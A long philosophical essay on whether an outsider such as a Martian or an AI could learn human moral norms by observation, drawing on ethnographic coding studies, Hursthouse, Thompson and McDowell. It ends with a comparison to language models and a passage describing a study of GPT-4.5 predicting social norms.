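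In one of several comments published with the study in *Current Anthropology*, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also make moral judgements about sex, the treatment of corpses, and hitting, none of which seems mainly about cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may turn out to govern cooperation about sex, and that people condemn hitting only when it is uncooperative, since they accept it as punishment or self-defence.

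Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both approve of fairness, so recording that approval does not settle how to divide the money. The philosopher David Wong raised a similar problem about conflicts between values. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers. Curry and colleagues accept that they could not measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that family came before group in some places and after it in others.

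Bloom also asked about utilitarians who deny any special duty to relatives, and anarchists who object to deference. The researchers answered that such people are "outliers". They are statistically rare, but so are umbrella jelly eggs that survive to become medusas, and so, probably, were the first people to condemn slavery. An outsider could not determine from the 962 observations whether a dissenter is a defective human or an unusually good one.

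The theory's standard is whether a behaviour promotes cooperation. By this standard, loyalty among bank robbers is bad because it sacrifices a larger form of cooperation to a smaller one, and one could condemn the harbour town on the same ground. But the preference for larger cooperation comes from the theory, not from the ethnographies, which record what people in 60 societies approved of. Many of those people put their own families first.

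### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Coding the whole archive by hand was too slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and used software to count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. The three authors and five colleagues suggested the first words. The authors then added related terms from a language database and removed obvious mistakes, such as "strike breakfast", which the software had generated from "strike break". Some odd choices remained, such as "paternoster", a prayer, in the family list.

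They used the scores to predict which paragraphs the earlier coders would have marked. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
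| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The predictions matched the hand coding about 80 per cent of the time, but the coders had marked only 138 of 2,436 paragraphs for family values, so a program that marked none would have matched them 94 per cent of the time. The software marked 579 paragraphs, of which only 110 were correct. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are, but argue that because it gave similar results for paragraphs from both sets of societies, the true figures are probably similar too. This is plausible if the software makes the same mistakes in both sets, but nobody has hand-coded the other 196 societies to check.

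Counting words also cannot separate praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" receive the same score, so the counts alone show which topics ethnographers wrote about, not what people approved of.

Alfano and colleagues learned more when they read some of the paragraphs themselves. They found several groups that admired certain thefts, including Bedouin who took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among the Sarakatsani, shepherds in Greece, even the victims admired an animal thief who got away with it, although his courage did not make the theft legal. Alfano and colleagues treat these as conflicts between two of the seven values. That explanation fits the Greek case well, but it fits the !Kung San of southern Africa less well. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San place no value on fighting, and their heroes are healers. No competing value seems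 to override bravery in battle there.

The software was hardly an outsider, because it worked from a dictionary that people had written, unlike the AI models that now predict human norms from text. The authors describe this dictionary as making experts' implicit knowledge explicit. The paragraphs also came from people who had lived among those they described and asked them questions, and even these observers could disagree. One reported that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid, while another reported that they recognise no moral obligation to return a favour. The second observer recalled a Navajo man who had said to him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day," but it is unclear whether the man was explaining Navajo ethics or joking.

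## Why acting for reasons separates human norms from human behaviour

The researchers who studied humans as zoologists study other animals learned a good deal about what people do and approve of, but could not tell from their records whether people were right to approve of it. In chapter 10 of *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse gives a reason to expect this gap. She concludes that because humans act for reasons, "characteristic of the species" means something different when applied to them.

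### Hursthouse's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Other animals have a fairly fixed way of living, which they cannot choose to change.
2. Humans live in very different ways. Beyond a few commonplaces, nobody could list how humans characteristically raise children or enjoy themselves.
3. Humans can also question almost any arrangement and try to change it.
4. So no particular arrangement is characteristic of humans as hunting in packs is characteristic of wolves.
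5. What is characteristic of humans is living in "a rational way", which Hursthouse defines as "any way that we can rightly see as good".
6. People can be wrong about what is good, however many of them agree. So what most people do does not settle what is characteristic of humans.

A male bear leaves the female to raise their cubs alone, and there is no point in telling him that fathers should help. A human father who leaves all the childcare to the mother may be following the custom of his village, but he can ask, "Is that a good way to go on?" *Part III. Rationality*, a synopsis of Hursthouse's chapters, gives this as the central question. An observer who recorded the custom as the human norm would be assuming that the answer is yes.

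Hursthouse accepts that, on her definition, very few humans may be living in the way that is characteristic of humans, as Copp and Sobel note. She also does not think the past shows which ways of living are open to us. In a passage that Clewell (2011) quotes in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, she writes that "there is no knowing what we can do from what we do do." For example, a complete record of human life up to 1800 would include no women elected to a national parliament, but the Finns elected 19 in 1907.

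Clewell extends the point to the body. Foot thought that a human with a malformed larynx lacks something humans need, because human life depends on speech. Clewell replies that some mute people flourish partly because of how they have responded to being mute, for instance by finding work helping other mute people.

An outsider could answer that these people still use language, in signs or in writing, so the monograph should say that humans need language and usually produce it with a larynx. This correction is sensible, and an observer could make many others like it, but each one makes the description more general and so less useful for judging individuals. "Humans raise their young somehow" is true everywhere, but it gives no grounds for criticising a father who leaves it all to the mother.

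### What "rightly" adds

Much of this argument also applies to other animals. Most mayflies die before they breed, so we cannot tell what is characteristic of mayflies just from what most of them do. Behaviour can vary between groups of the same species. Some neighbouring populations of killer whales, for example, hunt different prey. Animals can take up new habits too. In the 1920s, blue tits in England began pecking through the tops of milk bottles to get at the cream, and ornithologists simply added this to what they knew about blue tits.

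The added word "rightly" means that an outsider has to find out both whether people see their way of living as good and whether they are correct. Without it, a rational way would be any way of living that people see as good, and the outsider could discover that by asking them and noting what they defend.

An observer of mayflies can ignore the many that die young and describe the few that breed, because breeding shows which ones have completed the life cycle. Hursthouse's definition provides no similar sign for humans. It does not pick out the people who live longest, have the most children or feel most contented. The observer would have to know who was living well before knowing whom to describe.

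Copp and Sobel complain that the definition is close to empty. Deer escape predators by being swift, so we learn something when we are told that a deer ought to be swift. We learn much less from the claim that humans ought to do what they can rightly see themselves as having reason to do. Hursthouse could reply that she never promised to derive a list of duties from human nature. An outsider would still be disappointed, because the definition does not identify any particular way of living as good.

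Buhler (2016), who defends Foot, is more optimistic. He treats "humans are practical, rational primates" as an ordinary statement about a life form that both describes humans and sets a standard for them. He concludes that people can know the norms of human life from an "external" scientific point of view as well as from an "internal" ethical one.

An outsider could detect some bad reasoning without taking a moral view, as when a woman who wants to cross a river burns her only boat, or a man trusts thin ice because he is in a hurry. But a swindler may choose his means well and never deceive himself. To find fault with his reasoning, an observer would have to say that he is wrong about what is worth having. Buhler calls practical reasoning the ability to pursue perceived goods and avoid perceived evils. The swindler has that ability, so the observer would still need to know which perceived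 goods are really good.

### A wolf that can ask why

The philosopher John McDowell, whose work Hursthouse draws on, illustrates the difference in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it has hunted with its pack, as wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as letting the others hunt and still eating, and ask why it should join in. If someone tells it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask what it should do.

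Part of the difficulty is logical. "Humans have 32 teeth" and "I am a human" do not together imply that I have 32 teeth, and "wolves need to hunt together" does not imply that this wolf needs to hunt today. In a passage that Clewell quotes, McDowell calls this the "logical impotence" of such statements. McDowell adds that reason allows anyone who is deliberating to "step back" from whatever nature seems to require.

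More detailed facts would not remove the problem. Suppose that eight wolves kill a deer on 20 per cent of their hunts and seven wolves on 19 per cent, and that each deer provides 40 kilograms of meat, which all eight share equally. The average hunt then yields 8 kilograms if the rational wolf joins in and 7.6 kilograms if it doesn't. If it stays behind, the pack loses 0.4 kilograms, but the wolf's own share falls by only 0.05 kilograms, and it avoids the risk of being kicked by a deer. A naturalist could measure all of this. The wolf would then know how each choice affects itself and the rest of the pack, but not how much the other seven wolves should matter to it.

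On McDowell's account, a wolf that could reason might still join the hunt. It might decide that the pack's meals are worth the risk, and what wolves need might be one of its reasons. It would then be hunting because it judged the reasons good, rather than because wolves hunt. McDowell also argues that this thinking must be able to affect what the animal does. A wolf that could wonder whether to hunt but always ran with the others, whatever it concluded, would not be acting for reasons.

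The story may seem irrelevant to the outsider's project, which is to describe what a sound wolf does rather than give it a reason to do it. Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot similarly, denying that her view rests on an obligation to be a good human being. If the wolf's question were only about motivation, the monograph would not need to change.

If wolves could ask whether they should hunt, their answers would change how they live. Suppose one pack decides the chase injures too many of its members and starts herding deer. Another goes on hunting because it admires courage, and a few wolves live by stealing from the herders. Pack hunting is now one of several ways wolves live, and the wolves disagree about which is best. An outsider could describe each way of life in detail, but to say which is sound, it would have to judge the wolves' reasons.

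### Watching people criticise one another

The outsider can reasonably reply that humans praise and blame each other, argue, regret what they have done and reform their institutions, much of it in public. A natural history of humans that left this out would be as incomplete as one of honeybees that left out the dance. The outsider can therefore study what happens to the majority's habits when people criticise them, instead of assuming that those habits are the norm.

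In Britain in 1800, a gentleman who refused a duel could lose his reputation for courage. Critics called duelling murder, and by the middle of the century it had nearly disappeared. Few people have wanted it back. From this history, an outsider might decide to trust criticism that survives as people learn more, that its targets come to accept, and that later generations do not reverse.

The rule would work well when a criticism depends on a mistake of fact. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston physician, warned that hard study damaged young women's health. In 1885 an association of women graduates published a survey that found its members about as healthy as other women. A Martian could have run the same survey. Hursthouse also thinks that disagreements with our sexist ancestors often come down to facts about women, many of which we can see now and they could not.

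But people also make changes for the worse and call them reforms. From 1890, one Southern US state after another rewrote its constitution to keep black citizens from voting. Supporters said this would clean up elections. The restrictions lasted into the 1960s, and many of the people they harmed did not protest openly.

An outsider who applied its rule in 1940 might have counted these changes as successful reforms. It could then have improved the rule by ignoring silence that came from fear and giving equal weight to everyone affected. Both revisions are right, but a record of human conduct in 1940 would not have shown that, because some people thought black citizens' objections counted equally and others thought they did not. To side with either group, the outsider would have had to rely on a view about how humans ought to live.

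Naturalists also separate correct performances from faulty ones. Von Frisch could tell whether a bee's dance was accurate because he could check where the feeder was without relying on the bees. When a criticism of someone's behaviour rests on a claim about health, an outsider can check that claim in a similar way. But a man who refuses a duel and a man who despises him for it may agree about how many duellists die and still disagree about whether an insult is worth risking a life for.

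### What authority the four ends have

Hursthouse's four ends might give the outsider the independent check that the feeder gave von Frisch, because an observer can often see whether a practice serves those ends. In Clewell's account of promising, for example, children depend on adults for many years, and adults have to find food and shelter and teach the young, but also want time for friends and projects. Nobody can do all this alone, so people have to rely on each other to do things later, and promises make that possible.

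Eckert (2025) stresses that necessities of the sort Anscombe described are not sociological findings, and that people do not need sociology to understand what it means to keep a promise. That seems true of people who grow up making promises, but an outsider can still follow Clewell's reasoning and confirm each step by observation.

So an outsider could learn that humans need promises to achieve the four ends. That wouldn't settle whether a particular person has good reason to keep a promise, because that person can ask why the ends should guide them. Readers of Hursthouse disagree about how she would answer.

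Settegast reports that Julia Annas discusses an interpretation on which biology limits what reason can do. People can redesign their way of life, but human nature is the material they have to work with, and some designs will fail. For example, children in many kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, once slept in shared houses away from their parents. Parents increasingly objected, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had ended. An outsider could study such experiments and learn which arrangements humans find hard to sustain.

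Knowing which arrangements are sustainable would be useful, but people would still have to choose among a great many, including some very unjust ones. Settegast objects that limits on what people can sustain do not make any reason a good one.

Other critics think people may simply refuse the ends. Copp and Sobel turn this into a dilemma using Peter Singer's proposal that benevolence should ignore species. They suppose that Hursthouse is right and that this benevolence would serve the four ends badly. If it follows that we have no good moral reason to adopt it, then nature does determine how we should live, which Hursthouse denies. If it does not follow, then the benevolence might be good despite serving the ends badly, and she gives up the claim that the ends determine what counts as a virtue.

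The philosopher Christoph Halbig similarly says it is "simply not the case, neither descriptively nor normatively" that humans must aim at these ends. If he, Copp and Sobel are right, the outsider's knowledge is conditional. The outsider could establish that people who want their group to survive need courage, just as a chemist can establish how much of a drug will lower a fever, but not that anyone should want the group to survive.

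Settegast thinks these critics misunderstand what the ends are for. People seldom think about them when they act well. Someone keeps a promise because they made it, without thinking about the continuance of the species. In Settegast's view, the ends are the background that makes ethical argument intelligible. He compares them to Ludwig Wittgenstein's hinge propositions, which people do not argue for because their arguments depend on them. If someone objects to a plan because children will starve, everyone understands the objection. Someone who objected because the number of children in the village would no longer be prime would have to explain why that matters.

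On this account, a careful outsider could learn what an ethical argument is. It could tell a moral objection from a complaint about grammar, and could probably predict which considerations humans would find relevant. But people on both sides of an ethical argument already know these things, so this knowledge does not show which side is right.

Singer's proposal is also a problem for this account. Even people who disagree with him understand what he recommends and why, which is hard to explain if the four ends rule his proposal out. If the background of ethical thought leaves room for it, the ends restrict ethics less than Hursthouse supposed. Settegast's reading probably fits Hursthouse's text best, since she denies that the ends are meant to supply people's motives, but it gives the outsider a weaker check than the other uses of the list seemed to offer.

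### Repairing the boat at sea

Hursthouse would not expect an outsider to find a neutral way to check human norms. She thinks that attempts to derive ethics from a scientific description of humans tend to reach conclusions so unacceptable that they discredit the method. Her own defence of the virtues relies on beliefs about how human life goes, such as that liars lose their friends' trust. She holds that people cannot discover such facts by "observation or statistical analysis". Settegast's explanation is that we partly create these facts through what we do and what we treat as a reason.

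So people can only test their ethical beliefs against their other ethical beliefs. Hursthouse illustrates this with the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others.

A gentleman in 1820 might believe that a brave man answers every insult, that nobody should kill over a trifle, and that a father should not leave his children without support. He notices that these beliefs conflict and decides that courage does not require duels. His son may then wonder what honour is for, and his granddaughter why only gentlemen are supposed to have it. After enough changes like these, the family may have replaced every belief it started with, without anyone ever setting them all aside at once.

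This answers the charge that Hursthouse can only restate the prejudices of her upbringing, but it does not show that people who start from different ethical outlooks would end up with the same one. Clewell doubts that similar methods in McDowell and Martha Nussbaum can support moral realism when every belief is open to revision. In *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, Frey (2018) raises the related worry that if people learn what is good by being raised well, someone raised badly seems likely to remain ignorant of their own nature.

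An outsider starts without an ethical outlook to revise. It could learn one from the humans it studies and then revise it as they do, which is compatible with Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. But the outsider would then be relying on human views about how to live, so it would not be reading norms off behaviour.

This matters to naturalists too, because they face a dilemma that Frey describes. If they stress that norms are objective facts about a species, they struggle to explain how those facts guide someone deciding what to do, which is the problem the rational wolf faced. If they stress that people know the norms through being virtuous, they struggle to explain how this knowledge could also be "potentially accessible to a non-human knower", as ordinary facts about a species are.

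Frey thinks that naturalists cannot give up the claim that an outsider could know human norms. Without it, their view would be hard to distinguish from constructivism, which holds that moral truths depend on the practical judgements people make.

Frey's proposed solution comes from Thomas Aquinas. Humans share certain basic ends, and practical reason has to arrange them into a conception of how to live and apply it to each person's circumstances. An outsider might discover the shared ends much as a naturalist would, but it would still need some way to tell a good arrangement of them from a bad one.

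### Can human ends fit together?

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, doubted that any arrangement would be good enough. He argued that Darwin had removed the reason to expect human needs and capacities to fit together harmoniously, because they evolved piece by piece, without an overall purpose. A person may want a lasting marriage, sexual adventure, independence and a close community, but there may be no way of life that provides them all. Williams thought human history supported this pessimism.

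If he was right, Hursthouse's standard would be in trouble, because she asks whether traits serve the four ends together. She answers that neutral observation cannot settle the matter. One reader of history may see wars and massacres as proof that human nature is a mess, while another sees them as the result of people lacking the virtues. She thinks both readers have the same facts but interpret them through different ethical outlooks.

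Hursthouse adds that Williams's view would make it pointless to look for a good way to live. So anyone who thinks about how to live already assumes that their ends can be harmonised. She compares this to scientists' assumption that the universe is intelligible, which no experiment could establish in advance but which they need to do science.

This may show that people have to hope for harmony, but not that harmony is possible. Even the need for hope seems overstated. People who expect their ends to conflict can still try to make the conflicts less severe, just as someone who cannot repay all their debts still has reason to repay some. In *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (2012), Hursthouse grants that the evolutionary objections "raise significant challenges to our ethical thought quite generally", but denies that they undermine her kind of virtue ethics in particular.

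An outsider would not have to live a human life, so it would have no practical need to assume that human ends can be harmonised. It could treat this as an open question and look for people who had harmonised theirs. Copp and Sobel describe a possible example, a privileged member of a slave-owning society who goes along with slavery and enjoys a long life of love and achievement. Someone who spoke out against slavery there would risk losing all this. Hursthouse regards smiles as one sign that a life is enjoyable, and the outsider would see this person smile often. Hursthouse could reply that nobody truly flourishes in such a society, but the outsider could not learn that from the smiles.

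## Whether the human form can be known only by humans

Most people who hear about the contented member of a slave-owning society think that something is badly wrong with that life, and few of them reached this view by studying slave owners. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson thinks that humans have some knowledge of their own life form that does not come from observing humans, which might explain how they know this. The expert on the reef had nothing like this for the umbrella jelly, so an insider may have a source of knowledge that an outsider lacks. That alone does not show that the outsider cannot learn the same facts in some other way.

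### What people know without looking

Thompson disagrees on five points with an empiricist who thinks that all knowledge of living things resembles the expert's knowledge of jellies.

| Topic | The empiricist's view | Thompson's view |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a life form | It comes from experience. | It does not come from experience and may belong to logic. |
| The concept "human" | It comes from experience. | Humans have it a priori, meaning independently of experience. |
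| Thinking about a particular organism | This always rests on observation. | Adults can think about one organism, themselves, without it. |
| Facts about a particular organism | Only observation can reveal them. | People know some facts about themselves without it. |
| Facts about a life form | Only observation can reveal them. | Humans know some general facts about their own form without it. |

A Martian would also have the idea of a life form, so having it gives humans no advantage. Thompson reaches the other four points through the word "I".

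To think about a particular jelly, the expert must have seen it, found traces of it, or heard about it from someone who had. Someone who thinks "I have a wounded knee" may have needed to look at the knee, but did not need to look for the person the thought is about, because "I" refers to whoever uses it. Thompson points out that a person can use the phrase "the life form I bear" in the same way, without knowing how many teeth that life form has or whether anyone else shares it. Thompson thinks this phrase, unlike "the present King of France", must refer to something, because thinking is something that living things do, so anyone who thinks the phrase must have some life form.

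He concludes that "human" works rather like "I", in that it picks out the life form of whoever uses the concept. Martians might have a concept that works the same way, but they would use it to think about Martians.

*When is a concept a priori?* (2024), a paper in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, argues that this part of Thompson's case is unsound. The rest of his case may hold without it. Even if people have to learn from experience which creatures are human, they can think about "the life form I bear", and that phrase is all Thompson needs for his examples of knowledge from within.

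The simplest examples are hunger and pain, which people notice in themselves without examining their own behaviour. Thompson takes a more interesting example from Anscombe's work on intention. A man gets up from the kitchen table and says that he is taking the camera upstairs to put it away. He knows what he is doing, but he cannot have learned it by observing his movements, because he has only just stood up and might be about to do any number of things. He could be wrong, perhaps because he is confused and the house has no upstairs, but usually he would be right.

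Thompson then argues from the individual to the kind. One person can have a scar that nobody else has, but an organism can be hungry only if hunger has a place in the life of its kind. Similarly, someone can be doing long division only if they have learned some method of calculation. So a person who knows that they are hungry, in pain or acting on purpose can work out that their life form has the capacity for hunger, pain or purposeful action. This is a natural-historical judgement about humans, reached without studying any.

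These results are far from ethics, since dogs also feel hunger and pain. Thompson claims only that they create an opening, "however narrow", for the idea that people know some ethical norms in a similar way. A woman who thinks promises are to be kept would then know something about how a sound human reasons, and she would know it by reasoning that way herself. Some people would lack this knowledge, as some lack teeth.

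*The Representation of Life* gives a reason for wanting ethical knowledge to be independent of science. We usually excuse a nurse who poisons a patient from a mislabeled bottle, but not one who knew what was in the bottle and had never heard that poisoning people was wrong. If the principles of ethics were scientific discoveries, Thompson thinks, we would have to give up this distinction between ignorance of fact and ignorance of principle.

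### Reasons for Martians

On Thompson's approach, what counts as good reasoning depends on the kind of creature, just as what counts as good eyesight does. A house cat that cannot see a tomato ripening has nothing wrong with its eyes, but a human who cannot see it has a defect. If there are other kinds of reasoning animal, they may reason differently from us and have their own standards of irrationality.

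In Plato's dialogues, Callicles and Thrasymachus argue that justice is mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. Thompson likens the just person, as they see him, to a bonsai stunted by training. Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse reject this as an account of humans, but Thompson thinks they should allow that it might be true of Martians.

This is why Thompson separates a formal part of the theory from a substantive part. The formal part is an account of what it means to call an action or a person good, which is to judge them by the standards of a life form. Martians and Callicles could both accept this part unchanged. The substantive part is an account of which virtues or reasons belong to humans. Thompson addresses it to other humans because it is an attempt to put into words something that writer and reader both have in them.

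Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, divides the theory more finely, into three levels:

- **Logical.** Every animal that reasons about what to do can choose means to its ends, but different kinds may also reason in other ways. A species that only chose means to ends would have what Thompson calls a Humean form of life, after the philosopher David Hume. Its appetites would set its goals, and its thinking would work out how to reach them.
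- **Local.** Humans are not like this. They also act on thoughts such as "I promised Jones", even when keeping the promise does not help them get anything else they want.
- **Substantive.** The thoughts that move a sound human include considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence, even when these conflict with the person's other aims.

An outsider, such as a Martian, could do useful fieldwork on the local claim by watching how people judge choices. Thompson's own evidence for the claim is that people call choices reasonable or unreasonable, and advise for or against them, without closely studying what the person choosing wants.

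Suppose a Martian whose own species is Humean sees a woman repay 200 pounds to the estate of a dead friend. It would probably look for a hidden purpose, such as protecting her reputation. It could test this by finding loans that nobody else knew about, where the lender had died and the heirs were strangers to the borrower. If many borrowers still repaid, and explained that they had promised to, the Martian would have good evidence that humans keep promises simply because they made them, even if it had never felt bound by a promise itself.

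Thompson treats the substantive claim differently. He says that the place of justice in sound human reasoning is "not something we properly discover from a close study of human life", but "must be given to us from inside". He argues that by treating considerations of justice as reasons, humans help to make themselves the kind of animal for which these are reasons. He compares this to Immanuel Kant's "fact of reason", the idea that we are directly aware of the moral law and do not derive it from anything else. He accepts that our confidence in justice must, at a certain level, be groundless. If a species could live entirely by self-interest, its members would have the same sort of confidence in self-interest.

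This explains how someone could know about justice without studying humans, but people can be just as confident when they are wrong. Callicles was human, and so were the families in the harbour town who thought cheating strangers was all right. Thompson acknowledges that everyone's basic practical judgements come from upbringing and reflection. He also says that we can tell which upbringings are sound only by using those judgements. So a bad upbringing can leave a person with convictions that make it seem good.

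Lott argues in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012) that practically wise people have knowledge of goodness in human action. They do not have it as scientists, and it resembles the know-how of someone skilled in a craft. This seems more plausible than attributing the knowledge to all humans. It also means that being human is not enough to have it, and that an outsider who wanted to learn from the wise would first have to identify them.

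Thompson remarks that we have no insight into what would count as a reason among Martians. He says that the mind "goes blank" when we try to imagine it, as it does when we wonder what good eyesight would be for them. Martians who had never met humans would presumably be just as unable to imagine what counts as a reason for us. But the eyesight comparison suggests that fieldwork could help, as it did with blue tits' ultraviolet vision.

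Thompson describes people who have not studied Martians, so his example does not show that they would learn nothing from living among Martians for 50 years. He himself says that he might discover through a telescope that Martians have conceptual thought and act on it. Still, a visiting Martian would have no simple test of whether the reasons humans act on are good ones, whereas researchers can test an animal's vision by seeing what it can tell apart, whatever they think it ought to look at.

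### One fact known in two ways

Someone who wants to keep outsiders out of ethics might appeal to Thompson, but would need to keep two claims apart:

1. Humans can know part of their own life form without observing humans.
2. Nobody could know that part by observing humans.

Thompson argues that humans know something of the human form without observation. The outsider's project fails only if that knowledge cannot also be gained by observation, which does not follow from Thompson's claim. One person can learn by observation what another knows without it. For example, a man putting away a camera knows what he is doing without observing himself. His wife learns the same fact by watching him carry the camera upstairs and open the cupboard where they keep it.

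She may even know better than he does what he is doing. If he has absent-mindedly picked up the binoculars instead of the camera, she can see that he is wrong when he sincerely says he is taking the camera upstairs. She can correct him even though he has a way of knowing about his actions that she lacks.

Thompson applies the same point to life forms. A Martian investigator would learn by observation "the self-same facts" about human thought and action that humans can learn by reflection. He describes this as "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known". This makes it harder to use Thompson to argue that only humans can know the human form, although the facts he has in mind here concern basic human capacities, and he does not say the same about justice.

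His other arguments also leave the second claim unproved. The argument about the nurse concerns what humans must know without help from science, and a Martian could learn about nursing in any way. Even the phrase "from inside" describes how the knowledge must come to "us". Lott's comparison with crafts does not exclude observers either. A potter may know by touch when clay is dry enough to fire, while a chemist who has never made a pot can find out by measuring the water in it. However, the chemist can check the measurement by seeing which pots crack in the kiln, whereas people disagree about what would count as a comparable failure in a human life.

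Ometto's *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good* examines how far Anscombe's idea that one thing can be known in two ways works in ethics. An observer could make the natural-historical judgement "Human beings keep their promises", while a virtuous person deciding what to do might say "Promises are to be kept". The philosophers Ometto calls sophisticated naturalists hold that both sentences express the same truth, the first from outside and the second from within.

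The German philosopher Anselm Müller has developed the idea in most detail. In his account, a virtuous person who has promised to visit a sick neighbour goes straight from "I promised" to making the visit, without first working out what humans need and applying it to herself. Müller compares this to newly hatched sea turtles, which head for the ocean by instinct because turtles need to live there. A zoologist can explain where a hatchling is going without wanting to get into the water. Similarly, Ometto suggests, a Martian anthropologist could explain the woman's visit by saying that she is keeping her promise, as humans do, while the woman would need no anthropology to explain it herself.

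Ometto finds this picture attractive but doubts that ethics works like the camera case. The man settles what he is doing by deciding to take the camera upstairs, and before he decides, there is no answer for him to get right or wrong. If promise-keeping were good only because people were committed to it, they could not make sense of asking whether it was the right thing to be committed to. But if promise-keeping is good for humans whatever they think about it, their awareness of this does not make it true, whereas the man's intention helps make it true that he is taking the camera upstairs.

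This is a serious difficulty for Thompson and Müller, but it gives less reason to think an outsider couldn't learn human norms. If promise-keeping is good for humans whether or not they are committed to it, there is a fact for an outsider to discover, though it may not be clear how. If it is good because humans are committed to it, the outsider can study their commitments. The outsider would have trouble where those commitments conflict, as those of the harbour town and its crewmen do, but so do humans.

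Ometto ends by suggesting, more radically, that one person may be able to know what another is doing only because both take part in "the shared activity of self-conscious human living". This would exclude the outsider. The man's wife would know what he was doing partly because she lives the same kind of life, not by observation alone. A Martian watching through the window would see a body carry a box up some stairs without knowing what the man was doing.

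If this were true, it would support the second claim as well as the first. But Ometto offers it as speculation, and it is unclear why the shared activity would have to be human. By assumption, the Martian also acts for reasons and takes means to its ends. It puts its own tools away and may know what it is to carry something somewhere in order to store it. If living self-consciously is enough, the Martian qualifies. Anyone who thinks that one has to live a human life must show that nonhumans cannot recognize a human's reasons, and the fact that humans know those reasons from within does not show this.

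### What a linguist can learn from speakers

Thompson's comparison between naturalists and linguists is a better model for the outsider than the camera, because it is about learning general rules. A linguist who goes to a mountain village to study its language finds out who speaks it, what its words mean, and what particular people are saying to one another. She faces the same circle as the jellyfish expert, because she learns what words mean from what people say but can't understand what they say without some idea of what the words mean.

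With enough work she can also correct the villagers. If a shepherd tells her there is snow on the pass, and she has just crossed it and found bare rock, she can say that his claim is false. If she writes what philosophers call a truth theory for the language, she can say under what conditions any of its sentences is true.

The villagers did not need her research to speak their language. Thompson suggests in a note that part of the linguist's job is to state what competent speakers already know but have not put into words. In this case, an outsider learns through fieldwork the rules that insiders know from within, then uses them to assess what the insiders say. An outsider writing a monograph on humans would like to do the same for human conduct.

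But to correct the shepherd, the linguist needed to know what his words meant and what the pass was like. The villagers taught her what the words meant, and she learned about the pass by looking at the rock. Thompson includes the second condition when he says she can judge a statement "if it happens that she knows about the matter under discussion".

Suppose she next visits the harbour town, and a townsman tells her that the town treats its winter crews fairly. She knows what the town promised the crewmen and what it paid them. She has also heard the townspeople use the word "fair" when they divide a catch or settle a debt. If they all agree that fairness means keeping your word to anybody, she can show that the townsman's claim is false by his own standard.

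But the townspeople may sincerely believe that promises to strangers don't count. She could then conclude that their word means something like "fair among ourselves", in which case the townsman isn't talking about what she calls fairness. Or she could conclude that they mean what she means by "fair" and are badly mistaken about what it requires. Their habits of speech may not settle which translation is better. If she chooses the second, she still needs her own view of fairness to say that they are mistaken. A human linguist would probably already have one, but a Martian might not.

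The comparison with learning a language is also limited because speakers largely settle what their words mean. If everyone in the mountain village began to use the word for snow for hail as well, the word would come to cover hail. One villager could not be right about its ordinary meaning while all the others were wrong. Yet it seems that one person in a slave-owning society could be right that slavery was unjust while everyone else denied it. An outsider who asked enough people there, which is a good way to learn a language, would have got the wrong answer about slavery.

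Thompson might reply that justice is more like language than this suggests, since he thinks humans help to make justice a reason for them by treating it as one. That would seem to help the outsider, who could find the norms of justice in human practice as a linguist finds the rules of grammar in speech. But Thompson also says that humanity's bloody history is no more evidence against the place of justice in human life than the deaths of most jellies are evidence against the expert's monograph on them. If so, the outsider cannot find the norms of justice simply by counting how often people act justly.

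Thompson also leaves open the "very difficult problem" of how people come to understand human norms by growing up with the customs of one place. Linguists know a version of this problem, since everyone with a capacity for language grows up speaking particular languages. A linguist can describe two languages without saying that one is a better way for humans to speak. But suppose a second harbour hires its winter crews from the same countries and pays them what it promised. An outsider who learned to talk about wages and fairness exactly as the people of each harbour do would still have to decide which harbour had gone wrong.

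## How an AI's position differs from a field naturalist's

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are outsiders that can already talk about wages and fairness as people in either harbour would. They learned to do this mostly by reading, while a Martian with a telescope or a biologist studying wolves learns by watching.

| | Field naturalist | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | What the animals do | What people have written, including their arguments about how to live |
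| Source of correction | More observation and experiments | More text, and people's approval of its answers |
| Effect on the subjects | Usually small | Conversations can change what people value |
| Kind of thing | A living animal | Not a living thing |

### Learning from what people write

Language models train on enormous quantities of text in which people explain or judge human behavior, including diaries, sermons, court judgments and letters to advice columns. A naturalist studying wolves has no such record and must infer their reasons from what they do. The software that searched ethnographies for moral words could only count them, but a language model can answer questions about cases nobody has written about.

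In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested how much a model can learn about manners this way. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

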